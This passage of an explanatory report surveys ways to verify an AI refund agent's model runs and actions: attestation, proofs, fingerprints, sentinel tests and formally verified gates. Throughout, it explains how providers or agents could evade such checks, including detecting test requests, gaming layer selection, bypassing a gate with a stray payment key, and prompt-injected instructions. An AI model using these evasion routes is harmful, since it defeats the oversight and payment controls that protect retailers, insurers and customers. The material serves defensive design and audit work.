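The study's own remedy uses hardware attestation. A program in a protected processor reads the value and commits to it. The processor's signed report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order, and the proof includes a hash of the report, so nobody can swap in a different report or proof. The governance team also signs the fingerprint of the program allowed to read the value, so it must sign again whenever that program is rebuilt.

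So far the study has tested this only with a mock authority whose signing key anyone can derive. The tests show that the parts work together, but the mock setup provides no security and no timings for real hardware. The design must also protect data on its way into the protected processor. Some of these processors have no network connection of their own and receive everything through a host computer, which the prover may control. The program must therefore open its own TLS session with the source so that the host relays only encrypted data.

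None of this would expose the stolen passport. Someone would have to check the records against the real world. Rechecking 300 randomly chosen customers, at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, would cost $2,000. If all 300 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of entries are wrong, which in a database of a million could still mean 10,000 customers. Random checks are also bad at finding rare fraud. If 50 of the million accounts belong to fraudsters, the sample has only about a 1.5% chance of including one. The auditor would do better to concentrate on accounts with recent refund claims.

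Comparing independent sources can also help, such as checking an address with both the courier and the card company. The sources need to be truly independent, because two websites that carry the same news agency's story will repeat any mistake in it.

### Whether the payment arrived

Some tools take actions as well as returning information. When the agent asks the payment company to send $140, a zkTLS record can prove that the request reached the company's server and that the server returned "accepted". The money may still not arrive if the customer has closed her card account or a fraud check stops the transfer. Evidence that the refund settled has to come from a later payment-system record, such as a signed settlement report or a new zkTLS session that reads the refund's final status.

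If the retailer sends the request but the connection fails before a reply arrives, the record shows the instruction but not its outcome. Sending it again might pay the customer $280. Zhang and colleagues recommend that most queries in their system be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. A payment request can be idempotent if it carries a unique number and the payment company ignores any later request with the same number.

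The log should also distinguish a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) does this with a program outside the agent that signs a receipt for every tool call and reply. If the tool rejected the request before running, the agent can safely correct it and try again. If a payment call failed partway through, someone has to check with the payment company before the agent tries again.

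Other designs hold the payment until the proofs arrive. In *TessPay* (2026), a customer who hires an agent puts the fee into escrow controlled by a blockchain program. A separate verification service uses TLSNotary to witness the agent's assignment, model call and tool call, then combines the resulting proofs into one record. The program checks that record before releasing the fee. This protects the customer from paying for calls that never happened, but not from paying for bad work.

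*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* explains why such trades need an intermediary. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing, and if the seller delivers first, the buyer can refuse to pay. Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that no protocol between the two alone can guarantee a fair exchange. A blockchain program can be the intermediary when the payment is made on the same blockchain, because the ledger that releases the money also records the settlement. The program can't verify whether a card refund has arrived, so for the $140 it would again depend on the payment company's record.

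## Weaker evidence for the parts that are not proved

If a model company doesn't offer inference proofs, or a conversation is too long for its prover, a retailer that relies on the company's model can still give an insurer better evidence than the retailer's own word. Such evidence costs much less than a full inference proof, but every form of it either requires the insurer to trust someone or misses some kinds of cheating.

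### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the program loads, the hardware records a hash of its code, called the measurement. The program can then request a signed report that contains the measurement and a short piece of data, such as a hash of its output. Anyone can check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash of the published code.

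*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, published in March 2026, uses such reports to guard against a developer who advertises a safety check and then skips or weakens it. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions private, so users can't inspect the whole system. The design has four steps.

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and handles everything entering or leaving the agent, including tool calls.
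2. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail. The hardware signs a report with the measurement and a hash of the message and reply.
4. The user checks the signature, the measurement and the hash.

Jin, Duan and colleagues, who built the system, tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Replies took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave, and the guardrails took 28% to 30% longer. Each signed report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would have been enough without an enclave. For an agent that sends 100 replies an hour, the extra cost is less than a fifth of a cent per reply.

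The system detected every change in the simulated attacks, which altered the guardrail's code, the report or the reply. These tests show that the software checks what it should, but they don't test the hardware. Users must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. They must also trust any outside service that the wrapper calls. In the experiments, both the agent's model and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside servers. The report therefore showed that the wrapper had requested a safety verdict, but not how the classifier's host produced it.

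The classifier also caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can keep testing against a private copy until a misleading reply gets through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts, not executable code. They warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety.

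Attestation can cover a large model as well as a guardrail if the model runs inside suitable hardware. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points to a cloud service that already offers enclaves with GPUs. It also notes that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from an enclave through side channels, such as the timing of memory access. If an attacker obtained a signing key this way, every report signed with it would become worthless.

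### Opening random paths through a model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with a spot check. The provider commits to its execution trace, which lists the activation (output value) of every neuron in the network. The verifier already has a trusted commitment to the weights.

1. The provider runs the model and sends the output with a commitment to the trace.
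2. The verifier sends a random challenge, which selects one output neuron and a path from there back to the input.
3. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recomputes every neuron on the path and rejects the output if any value is wrong.

Suppose activations of 6 and 2 feed into a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1. If the activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron's opened activation must be 1. The path then continues through one of its two inputs.

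Checking isolated neurons would be less effective because similar models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers. A path always passes through the later layers, where the models differ more, and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

On an ordinary gaming GPU, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B for spot checks took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds for the trace and 2.4 seconds for the proof, but the trace needed about 3.4 megabytes of evidence, compared with 183 kilobytes for the proof. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap in proving time, taking about 9 milliseconds per token in a full batch. The trace appears to cover 64 tokens, which works out to about 0.09 milliseconds per token. Spot checks are therefore still about a hundred times as fast, though the two methods were measured on different models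 and GPUs.

The method works best against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights are very similar, and found measurable differences in every block. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the activations step by step towards the correct model's values. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and a better attack may exist.

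A provider that changes very little is much harder to catch. Llama 2 gives a score to each of 32,000 tokens. If the provider falsifies only the score for "approve", a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting there. The verifier could always start from the chosen token, but the provider could then try altering one of the 4,096 values in the layer before. A path would reach that value about once in 4,096 attempts. To catch the change with 95% probability, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths, or some 42 gigabytes of evidence if the paths shared no data. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

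The protocol isn't zero-knowledge either, because every check reveals some weights and activations. A customer who ran enough checks could collect much of a secret model.

A different protocol avoids the sampling problem by having two providers run the same request, and it works if at least one of them is honest. When their answers differ, a referee searches for the first step on which they disagree, halving the remaining range each time. For a trace of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the referee then checks only one small calculation. The customer pays for two runs and must be sure that the providers don't collude.

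### How repeated checks add up

If one check catches a cheat with probability p, then n independent checks catch at least one cheat with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, the chance that 100 checks catch none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

| Checks on dishonest replies | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

These figures apply when the provider cheats on every reply the customer checks. If it cheats on only 1% of replies and the customer picks replies at random, each check has a 0.05% chance of catching it. A hundred checks have about a 5% chance, and raising that to 99.3% takes 10,000 checks.

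The checks also have to be independent. If a method can't detect a certain kind of cheating, repeating it doesn't help. If the provider can recognise test requests, it can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. The customer should therefore choose which ordinary replies to check after the provider has committed to its computation.

Penalties can make a weak check more useful. Suppose a provider gains $140 from a cheat that the customer detects 5% of the time. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty is more than 0.95 × $140 ÷ 0.05 = $2,660. A contract could easily set such a penalty for a large provider, but the penalty won't deter a fraudster who plans to disappear.

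### Proving only some layers

NanoZK, Wang's prover, creates a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer of a model. The provider commits to the values passed between layers, and neighbouring proofs must use the same commitment. Without this link, the provider could prove that each layer was computed correctly but feed it values that the previous layer never produced.

The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, and different machines can work on them at the same time. But NanoZK isn't fast by current standards. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and one layer of that width took 94 seconds to prove on a processor. GPT-2 has a width of 768, and its 12 layers would take an estimated two minutes on 12 GPUs. FlashProve needs less GPU time for a far larger model. The layered design is still useful because an auditor can check only some of the layers.

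A partial audit gives full cryptographic assurance for the chosen layers and none for the others. If the auditor checks three of 12 layers at random, it has a 25% chance of catching a provider that tampered with one of them. Over ten requests with the same kind of tampering, the chance rises to 94%.

A shortcut that saves a lot of computing is much harder to hide. A provider that skips the work in six of the 12 layers escapes a three-layer audit only if all three chosen layers are among the six it computed, which happens about 9% of the time. A provider that replaces the whole model is caught as soon as the auditor checks any layer whose weights differ. But a single false layer near the end can turn "decline" into "approve", so full soundness still requires checking every layer.

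The auditor must choose which layers to check after the provider commits to the values between them. Otherwise the provider can tamper with layers that won't be checked. Wang suggests deriving the choice from a hash of those commitments, so that neither side controls it. But the provider can then retry in private until the hash selects layers it left alone, and if each attempt has a 25% chance of detection, this takes fewer than two attempts on average. It is safer for the auditor to send its own random choice.

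NanoZK can also favour the layers where errors affect the output most. Checking half the layers this way covered 65% of GPT-2's total sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. This helps find accidental faults, but a dishonest provider that knows how the layers are ranked can tamper with the lowest-ranked ones.

### Activation fingerprints and re-running

A verifier that has the model's weights can rerun the model and compare the results. To make the comparison easier, the provider can send a small fingerprint of its activations with the reply.

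*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses large values because rounding differences between GPUs affect small values more. A polynomial with 128 coefficients encodes the values and their positions in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass and accepts small differences from the encoded values.

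In tests on three models, TOPLOC accepted every honest run, including those on different GPUs. It rejected every run with the wrong model or an altered prompt, and every 16-bit run presented as 32-bit. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was much smaller, and Ong and colleagues expect to detect it reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and software.

They estimate that checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, and *VeriLLM* similarly estimates that checking takes about 1% of the computing used for inference. Both figures look optimistic for a busy service that already processes many requests at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that reading text in one pass often gives only three to five times the throughput of generating it. At that rate, re-running 5% of replies would add 1% to 1.7% to the computing needed to generate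 all the replies.

A more serious weakness of fingerprints is that they show the model would produce certain activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write "approve" itself, or let a cheap model write the whole reply, then run the correct model over the text and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the provider still has to run the correct model once, which removes much of the financial reason to cheat, but a retailer that wants a different decision would still have a reason to do so.

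Their other method, Token-DiFR, closes most of this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Both sides use the same random seed, so the verifier can work out which token the model should have picked, and the provider sends nothing extra. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. Activation-DiFR, an improved fingerprint, needed only two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints, but it doesn't check token choice.

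Token-DiFR has trouble detecting small changes when honest providers use different hardware. For one of the three models, its standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a slightly raised temperature from ordinary rounding differences. Averaging over hundreds of tokens can also hide a single altered token, so a verifier worried about one decision should also check for large deviations at individual tokens.

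*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to avoid this tolerance. A verifier can often reproduce a GPU's rounding if it knows details of the original run such as the software, the hardware and how the provider grouped requests. Cankaya reproduced outputs exactly by emulating one type of Nvidia GPU on another. The verifier can then reject any difference, which leaves a provider less room to hide messages in the output or run unreported work alongside it. The provider has to keep accurate records, and the method fails if the software uses certain operations whose order isn't fixed.

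All these methods need a verifier with the weights, so for a closed model the customer has to trust an auditor. VeriLLM spreads that trust over several verifiers and assumes that at least one is honest. Since providers rarely cheat, a verifier could save work by approving everything. VeriLLM therefore makes verifiers commit to their own results and reveal random parts, and they lose a deposit if those parts are wrong. *TensorCommitments* (2026) avoids re-running the model by checking selected layers against commitments. It reports overheads of 0.97% for proving and 0.12% for checking but, like other sampling methods, can miss changes outside its sample.

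### Verification from private inference

Private inference lets a provider run a model without seeing the prompt. One version, secure multi-party computation, splits the data into random-looking shares held by two servers, so neither can read the data alone. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use this secrecy to hide a test inside each request.

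The customer inserts three tokens, called sentinels, at random places in the prompt. Attention rules keep them separate from the real text, so they don't affect the answer. The customer already knows the scores the correct model gives for the sentinels and compares the provider's scores with those. A provider that can't tell the sentinels from the prompt has to process every token correctly to be sure of passing.

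The scores identify a model very precisely. Ordinary rounding changed them by at most about 11 on the paper's distance measure, while one more training step changed them by at least 471. But a provider that processes only some tokens may still escape detection. With a 128-token prompt and three sentinels, skipping one random token goes unnoticed 98% of the time, although it saves almost no work. Skipping half the tokens goes unnoticed about one time in eight.

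A second protocol adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's tokens, and a small program predicts the pattern from the model's output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern for that token. But the program is right only about 99% of the time even when the provider is honest. If errors at different tokens were independent, a check that required all 128 tokens to match would reject an honest provider 72% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches would fix this but would also let a dishonest provider skip a few tokens.

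For Llama-2-7B, this protocol took about 22 seconds to produce one token, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. That advantage has disappeared with newer provers. The protocol took 38 minutes to produce a 100-token reply, whereas FlashProve can prove a request of up to 1,024 tokens for a larger model in about one minute, though on a faster GPU. The protocol makes sense for a customer who already needs private inference, because the sentinels add little overhead and a zero-knowledge inference proof doesn't hide the prompt from the provider.

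The customer must trust whoever prepared the expected scores and trained the noise predictor. The customer must also trust the two servers not to collude, because together they could read the prompt and find the sentinels. Pal and colleagues suggest using the same tests inside hardware enclaves, so that the tests would provide some protection if an attacker forged the attestation.

### Single decisions and repeated checks

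| Evidence | Cost in tests | What the verifier trusts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inference proof, FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time of inference | Cryptography and the checking program | Nothing within the proved computation |
| Hardware attestation | Replies take 25–38% longer | The hardware's operator or maker, and outside services | Broken hardware or a flaw in the attested program |
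| Random paths | 5.8 ms to commit to a short text | The weight commitment | Changes to only a few values |
| Partial layer proofs | Part of the cost of a full audit | Cryptography and a late, random choice of layers | Tampering in the other layers |
| TOPLOC fingerprints | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a re-run | Whoever re-runs the model | Text written by someone else |
| Token-DiFR | A re-run | Whoever re-runs the model | Changes small enough to look like rounding |
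| Private inference with noise | About 22 seconds per output token | Separate servers and the prepared tests | A few skipped tokens |

Suppose the refund agent's model recommends a $5,000 payment that the retailer allows only in exceptional cases. A 5% chance of detecting a false recommendation helps little, because there may be no second payment to check. The best evidence is a full inference proof, which would cost about five cents when made alone, if the model company offers one and the text is short enough. For a longer text, the next best choice is attestation of the whole model run, if the insurer accepts the hardware's operator. An auditor with the weights and an exact record of the run could also repeat the run before the retailer pays.

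The methods that need less computing are suited to checking a provider that handles many requests and might cut costs on a noticeable share of them. Out of a million requests a day, a customer could have an auditor check 1,000 with Token-DiFR. Based on Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of how much faster checking a reply is than generating it, this would add about 0.02% to 0.03% to the computing needed to generate the replies. If the provider used a weaker model for 1% of requests, the sample would almost certainly include some of them, and with enough text the auditor could detect the switch. But a single altered refund decision would have only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample.

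## Enforcing the proved rules and labelling the rest

Sampling can easily miss a single altered refund decision. A gate limits the effect of any decision, because the payment system pays only when the refund rule allows it.

This lets the retailer promise its insurer that no refund outside the rules will go out, whatever the model writes, as long as three assumptions about the unproved parts hold.

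1. Money leaves only when the gate releases it.
2. The gate releases a refund only if a valid proof shows that the committed rule allows that refund.
3. The committed rule is the one the parties agreed on, and the data it reads is correct.

None of the premises is about the model, so the conclusion holds even if the model is malicious. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind. The theorem assumes that a monitor intercepts every action and correctly translates it into the events that the rules refer to, but it assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The translation matters because a single request to fetch a web page can set off several events, and the rules can't block an event that the translation misses.

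*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which describes another such gate, raises the objection that theorems like this are nearly circular because they show that a gate that enforces the rules enforces the rules. The reply is that mathematics settles only the second premise. The first and third are facts about a particular installation, and most of the work is making them true.

### From provable contracts to gated tool calls

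In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed that a program should come with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the idea from programs to actions in the physical world. Under a "provable contract", secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before a machine carries it out. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. The hardware could accept digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs or formal proofs as evidence. Further contracts would restrict changes to the first ones, for instance by requiring a vote.

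Tegmark and Omohundro wanted more than a gate. They expected powerful AI systems to become ordinary code that carries its own proof, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. They also argued that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. That argument applies only to the system as modelled. A fraudster with a stolen passport could succeed even if the modelled payment software has no flaw.

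In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro puts the gate between an untrusted AI and whatever it acts on. Each participant proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the contract, and it goes ahead only if the proof verifies. He says this requires secure hardware, precisely stated rules and a connection to existing contract law. This is close to the proposal to prove only an agent's rules.

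*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea for tool calls. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. For each tool call, a program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove. The agent writes the proof in Lean, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address it read in a malicious email. Neither call has a valid proof, so the Airlock blocks both without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

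With the refund rule, the retailer decides in advance which payments are acceptable. The family instead states what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each payment keeps it true. Suppose the agent has committed €1,850 and wants a €140 room with a possible fee of €20. The total could reach €2,010, so no proof exists. For a €125 room, the total can't exceed €1,995, and the agent can prove that. This approach gives the agent more freedom than a fixed limit per payment, but the agent, or a separate prover working for it, must be able to write formal proofs. These proofs aren't zero-knowledge, because the Airlock holds the data and checks the proof itself.

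### A gate on every route

In computer security, the first premise is called complete mediation, the principle that every access to every object needs a check. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes it from two computer scientists who wrote in the 1970s. A check on the refund agent's payment tool does not satisfy the principle if the agent can also run a shell command and find an old payment key on the server. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists other routes that designers may miss, including retries, background workers and direct calls to a supplier's software library.

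Recent designs close these routes at different points.

- At the credentials: *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that a record of actions is complete if only the component that carries them out holds the credentials for doing so.
- At the receiving system: *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) has cloud services reject every request for a change that doesn't come with the gate's own credentials.
- At the network: *Stop Means Stop* uses the operating system's kernel to refuse every connection from a tool except one to the gate.

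An insurer should prefer the check to happen at the receiving system, because the retailer controls its own servers and could hand out a second key or lift a network restriction. If the payment company requires a valid proof for every refund from the agent's account, the retailer can't bypass the check by changing its own software.

*ZeroGate* recommends testing a gate by trying to bypass it. The operator calls the payment company directly with the agent's real credentials, then switches the gate off and checks that no other program can still send a refund. The research version of the design would fail against an attacker who held its access token. *ZeroGate* therefore recommends that operators label any route they only observe and leave uncovered routes out of their enforcement claims.

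### Why a proof about the log comes too late

Some systems check the rules after the agent has finished. *AgentProof*, by the developer dvelton, demonstrates this with a zero-knowledge proof that a session's log complied with a secret policy. The verifier receives a commitment to the policy, a fingerprint of the log and a single answer, compliant or not. dvelton lists the limits in a table, given here in slightly plainer words.

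| Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|
| The logged actions comply with the compiled policy | Which model ran, or that it ran correctly |
| The policy matches its commitment | What the prompt and hidden instructions were |
| The log matches its fingerprint | That the agent ran the policy at all |

The last entry on the right matters most for a contract. An agent could work all day with no limit on refunds, and if it happened to stay under $200, its operator could prove compliance that evening. If it paid $5,000 by mistake, the operator could delete that payment from the log before taking its fingerprint, and the proof would still verify. AgentProof is also only a demonstration, and its proof system uses a test setup that dvelton calls insecure for real use.

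Signatures and hash chains protect only the entries that someone wrote, so they don't solve this problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates the integrity of a log from its completeness and argues that only a record the agent doesn't write can test completeness. In an invented case, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat before one email went out. The mail gateway's records show that the email was delivered, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. The server's records for another email are lost, so an auditor can't tell whether a person approved it.

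For refunds, the payment company's statement can serve the same purpose as the mail gateway. Suppose it lists 1,214 refunds for March and the retailer's log has 1,213. If the extra refund was for $900, it contradicts the claim that the agent never paid more than $200. If it was for $60, the limit held, but nobody can tell from the log whether the customer was verified.

A gate can prevent such gaps. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a log as complete by construction when no action can take effect before its entry is committed. The gate writes the entry before it releases the money. It should record blocked requests too. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) has separate records for actions that ran, partly ran, never ran or are pending, and scores each action by the share of expected receipts that arrived. A refund that bypassed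 the system has no expected receipts, so the score can't reveal it.

### A verdict before the action

Fatonie and colleagues' draft standard for secret policies, now numbered ERC-8354, requires a zero-knowledge check before an action runs on a blockchain. A policy engine outside the blockchain evaluates the proposed action and proves the verdict. The action runs only after a blockchain program called the guard verifies the proof.

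The Ethereum draft requires the guard to make nine checks in a fixed order. These include checking that the verdict is "allow", has not expired, has not been used before, names the party submitting it and refers to a policy still in force. The program that performs the action recomputes the action's fingerprint from what it is about to do, instead of accepting one from the caller. A refusal comes with one of three reasons: a rule forbade the action, no rule permitted it, or the engine couldn't evaluate the policy. An operator might retry if the engine couldn't evaluate the policy, but not if a rule forbade the action.

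Complete coverage is easier on a blockchain because a program can hold the money. *ERC-8366*, a related draft, uses such a program to release funds only when given a proof that the payment meets the owner's registered policy. *ERC-8150* requires a proof that an agent's payments match what the user signed. A card refund has no such program, so the retailer depends on the payment company to enforce the gate.

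In August 2026, the working circuit for ERC-8354 could prove only that an action was on an approved list, and nobody had audited the code. The draft calls for a fixed interpreter that reads the secret rules as data, so that changing the rules every week wouldn't require a new verifier on every blockchain. The circuit didn't yet work this way.

The proof also doesn't show that the interpreter follows the policy. An interpreter that ignores its rules and always answers "allow" still produces proofs that verify. Fatonie and colleagues propose addressing this with a public register of who wrote and reviewed each interpreter, which they describe as a claim that others can contest.

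The draft acknowledges that an agent can't act while the policy engine is offline, and that an agent that is refused can't tell whether the engine correctly applied a harsh rule or misapplied a fair one. Delays in copying policy updates between blockchains create another problem, which the draft handles by accepting an old policy for a set period. With a period of one hour, as in its tests, a permission that the company has withdrawn could still release money for up to an hour, unless the company shuts down the whole policy at once.

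### LEANGUARD

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed test of a formally verified gate. The model proposes an ordinary tool call and writes no proofs. LEANGUARD then takes four steps.

1. It reads the current state of the order or account from the database. Text in a tool's reply doesn't count as evidence, so an injected note that says "the customer has agreed" has no effect.
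2. It evaluates the rules, which designers have written in Lean. A permit must cover the call, every requirement must hold and no prohibition may apply. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has looked up the order.
3. If any information is missing or malformed, it refuses the call.
4. If the rules allow the call, it records the call before running the tool, so that the agent can't repeat a one-time action while the result is unknown.

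After a refusal, the agent can receive feedback that names the failed rule and suggests a remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm.

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customers who need help with shopping, flights or phone service. The policies for these three areas took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. The second benchmark, DTap, tests how agents handle prompt injection. Its direct attacks come in the user's message, and its indirect attacks are hidden in data that the agent reads.

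| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: conversations in which a forbidden call took effect | At least 2.0% | 0% |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The 2.0% is 28 of 1,390 conversations, which contained 33 forbidden calls. It is a lower bound because the calls were counted afterwards from records that don't show whether the customer had agreed. With LEANGUARD in place, no forbidden calls took effect, but this follows from the design, since the same rules determine which calls run and which count as violations. A language model that checked conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of them without the guard and 6.5% with it. The model made mistakes, but the 6.5% also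 included violations of real requirements that the Lean rules left out.

The small fall in completed tasks on τ²-bench could be due to chance. Without feedback, the share completed fell to 68.9%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Completion of shopping tasks, which are closest to the refund agent's work, fell more, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback. One rule that was stricter than the benchmark's own policy may have contributed.

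On DTap, most of the harmless tasks failed because the test let the agent read data but not change anything, so it could not book a trip or place a trade. The overall attack figures therefore overstate the protection that a more useful agent would have. Phone-service tasks rarely needed changes, and there LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% while the completion rate for harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. About a tenth of the unguarded DTap runs and a seventh of the guarded ones had no score, often because the conversation grew too long.

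Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for small corrections to refused calls, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. Lean found a provably acceptable correction for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. They ran this search on stored conversations, and the agents never saw the results.

#### A theorem about the gate and a proof about one refund

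Lean checked that LEANGUARD's program allows a call exactly when the policy's formal meaning does, for every possible history of events. This check happens once, when the designers build the policy, and individual calls don't come with a proof.

Like any formal proof, this theorem doesn't show whether the retailer ran LEANGUARD on a particular refund. A zero-knowledge proof would show the insurer that it did.

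The retailer could combine the two by running a formally verified policy checker inside a zkVM and proving each verdict. The theorem would then cover the step that Fatonie and colleagues leave to human reviewers. Somebody would still have to trust the compiler that turns the Lean program into machine code, the database that supplies the facts and the people who wrote the rules.

### The refund agent's contract

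Zhao argues that a claim about an agent is checkable only if it names a policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The retailer's promise to its insurer might therefore read: "From 1 to 31 December, under version 7 of our refund policy, the agent's account will pay no refund above $200, no refund to a customer whose record isn't marked verified, and no more than $1,000 a day in total." The table below would accompany it.

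| Part | Evidence label | Assumption | Remedy if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | Proved for each refund | The circuit matches the written policy, and the proof software has no serious bug | The retailer bears the loss and corrects the circuit |
| Gate | Signed by the payment company | It demands a valid proof for every refund and keeps the daily total | The payment company repays any refund it made without a proof |
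| Customer's status | Signed by the identity-checking company | It checked the right person carefully | It compensates the insurer up to an agreed limit |
| Prompt and hidden instructions | Asserted by the retailer | The agent used the instructions that the retailer disclosed | The insurer may inspect them after a complaint |
| Model's decision | Sampled by an auditor | The model company also ran the named model on requests outside the sample | It pays a penalty, and the retailer reviews recent refusals |
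| Guard model | Attested by hardware | The hardware is secure, and the guard catches most misleading messages | The retailer honours what the agent told the customer |
| Payment | Signed settlement report | The report matches what the bank did | The payment company corrects the payment |
| Log | Signed by the retailer and compared with the payment company's statement | The statement lists every refund | The insurer doesn't cover unmatched refunds |

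Only the first three rows support the promise about refunds. If they hold, a fraudster who controls every word the model writes can take at most $1,000 a day, or $31,000 in December. An insurer can set a premium for that risk. If the gate row fails, the loss has no fixed limit, even if the model behaves well.

The model's rows matter more to customers, since a wrongly refused refund costs the insurer nothing. The sampled label means that an auditor would probably notice a pattern of such refusals but might miss an individual customer's.

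The retailer can add rows as needed. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a gate that applies its policy to facts signed by responsible institutions and accepts a zero-knowledge or hardware proof for anything that has to be calculated. Each completed action produces a signed receipt that a later rule can require. For example, the retailer could withhold the refund for a returned lamp until its warehouse system has issued a receipt for the parcel.

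### Keeping different evidence in one record

A contract like this produces several kinds of evidence, and anyone checking a claim needs to find the right piece for it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (2026) describes a format for part of this task. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

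Each entry in the record contains fingerprints of the model, its output and usually its input. It also contains a zero-knowledge inference proof or a hardware report, or points to one of each. When an entry points to both, the hardware report is ready at once and the zero-knowledge proof comes later. A hash tree joins the entries, and its root goes into the access token that the agent presents to other services. The much larger proofs stay in a separate registry. The verifier also checks that the output's fingerprint matches a companion log of what the agent produced, so nobody can attach an old proof to a new answer.

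The draft requires more evidence for riskier actions. Reading data requires no evidence about the model, a financial decision requires a hardware report, and the most serious actions require both a hardware report and a cryptographic proof. The draft also lists what people have to trust for each kind of evidence, such as the cryptography or the hardware's manufacturer.

Krishnan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs could handle models of about 100 million parameters and took minutes to hours. FlashProve has since passed both limits. A retailer could now ask for both kinds of evidence even for an ordinary refund, if the prompt is short and the model company offers the proofs.

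The format doesn't fully cover contracts like those in the table. It treats fixed rules as steps that need no proof, because anyone with the inputs can repeat them. The insurer can't repeat a check on a customer record it isn't allowed to see, so the retailer would need another entry type for rule proofs. The proposal is also far from a standard. Its first version had an expiry date of 19 September 2026, and the IETF treats all such drafts as work in progress.

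### Permitted actions can do harm

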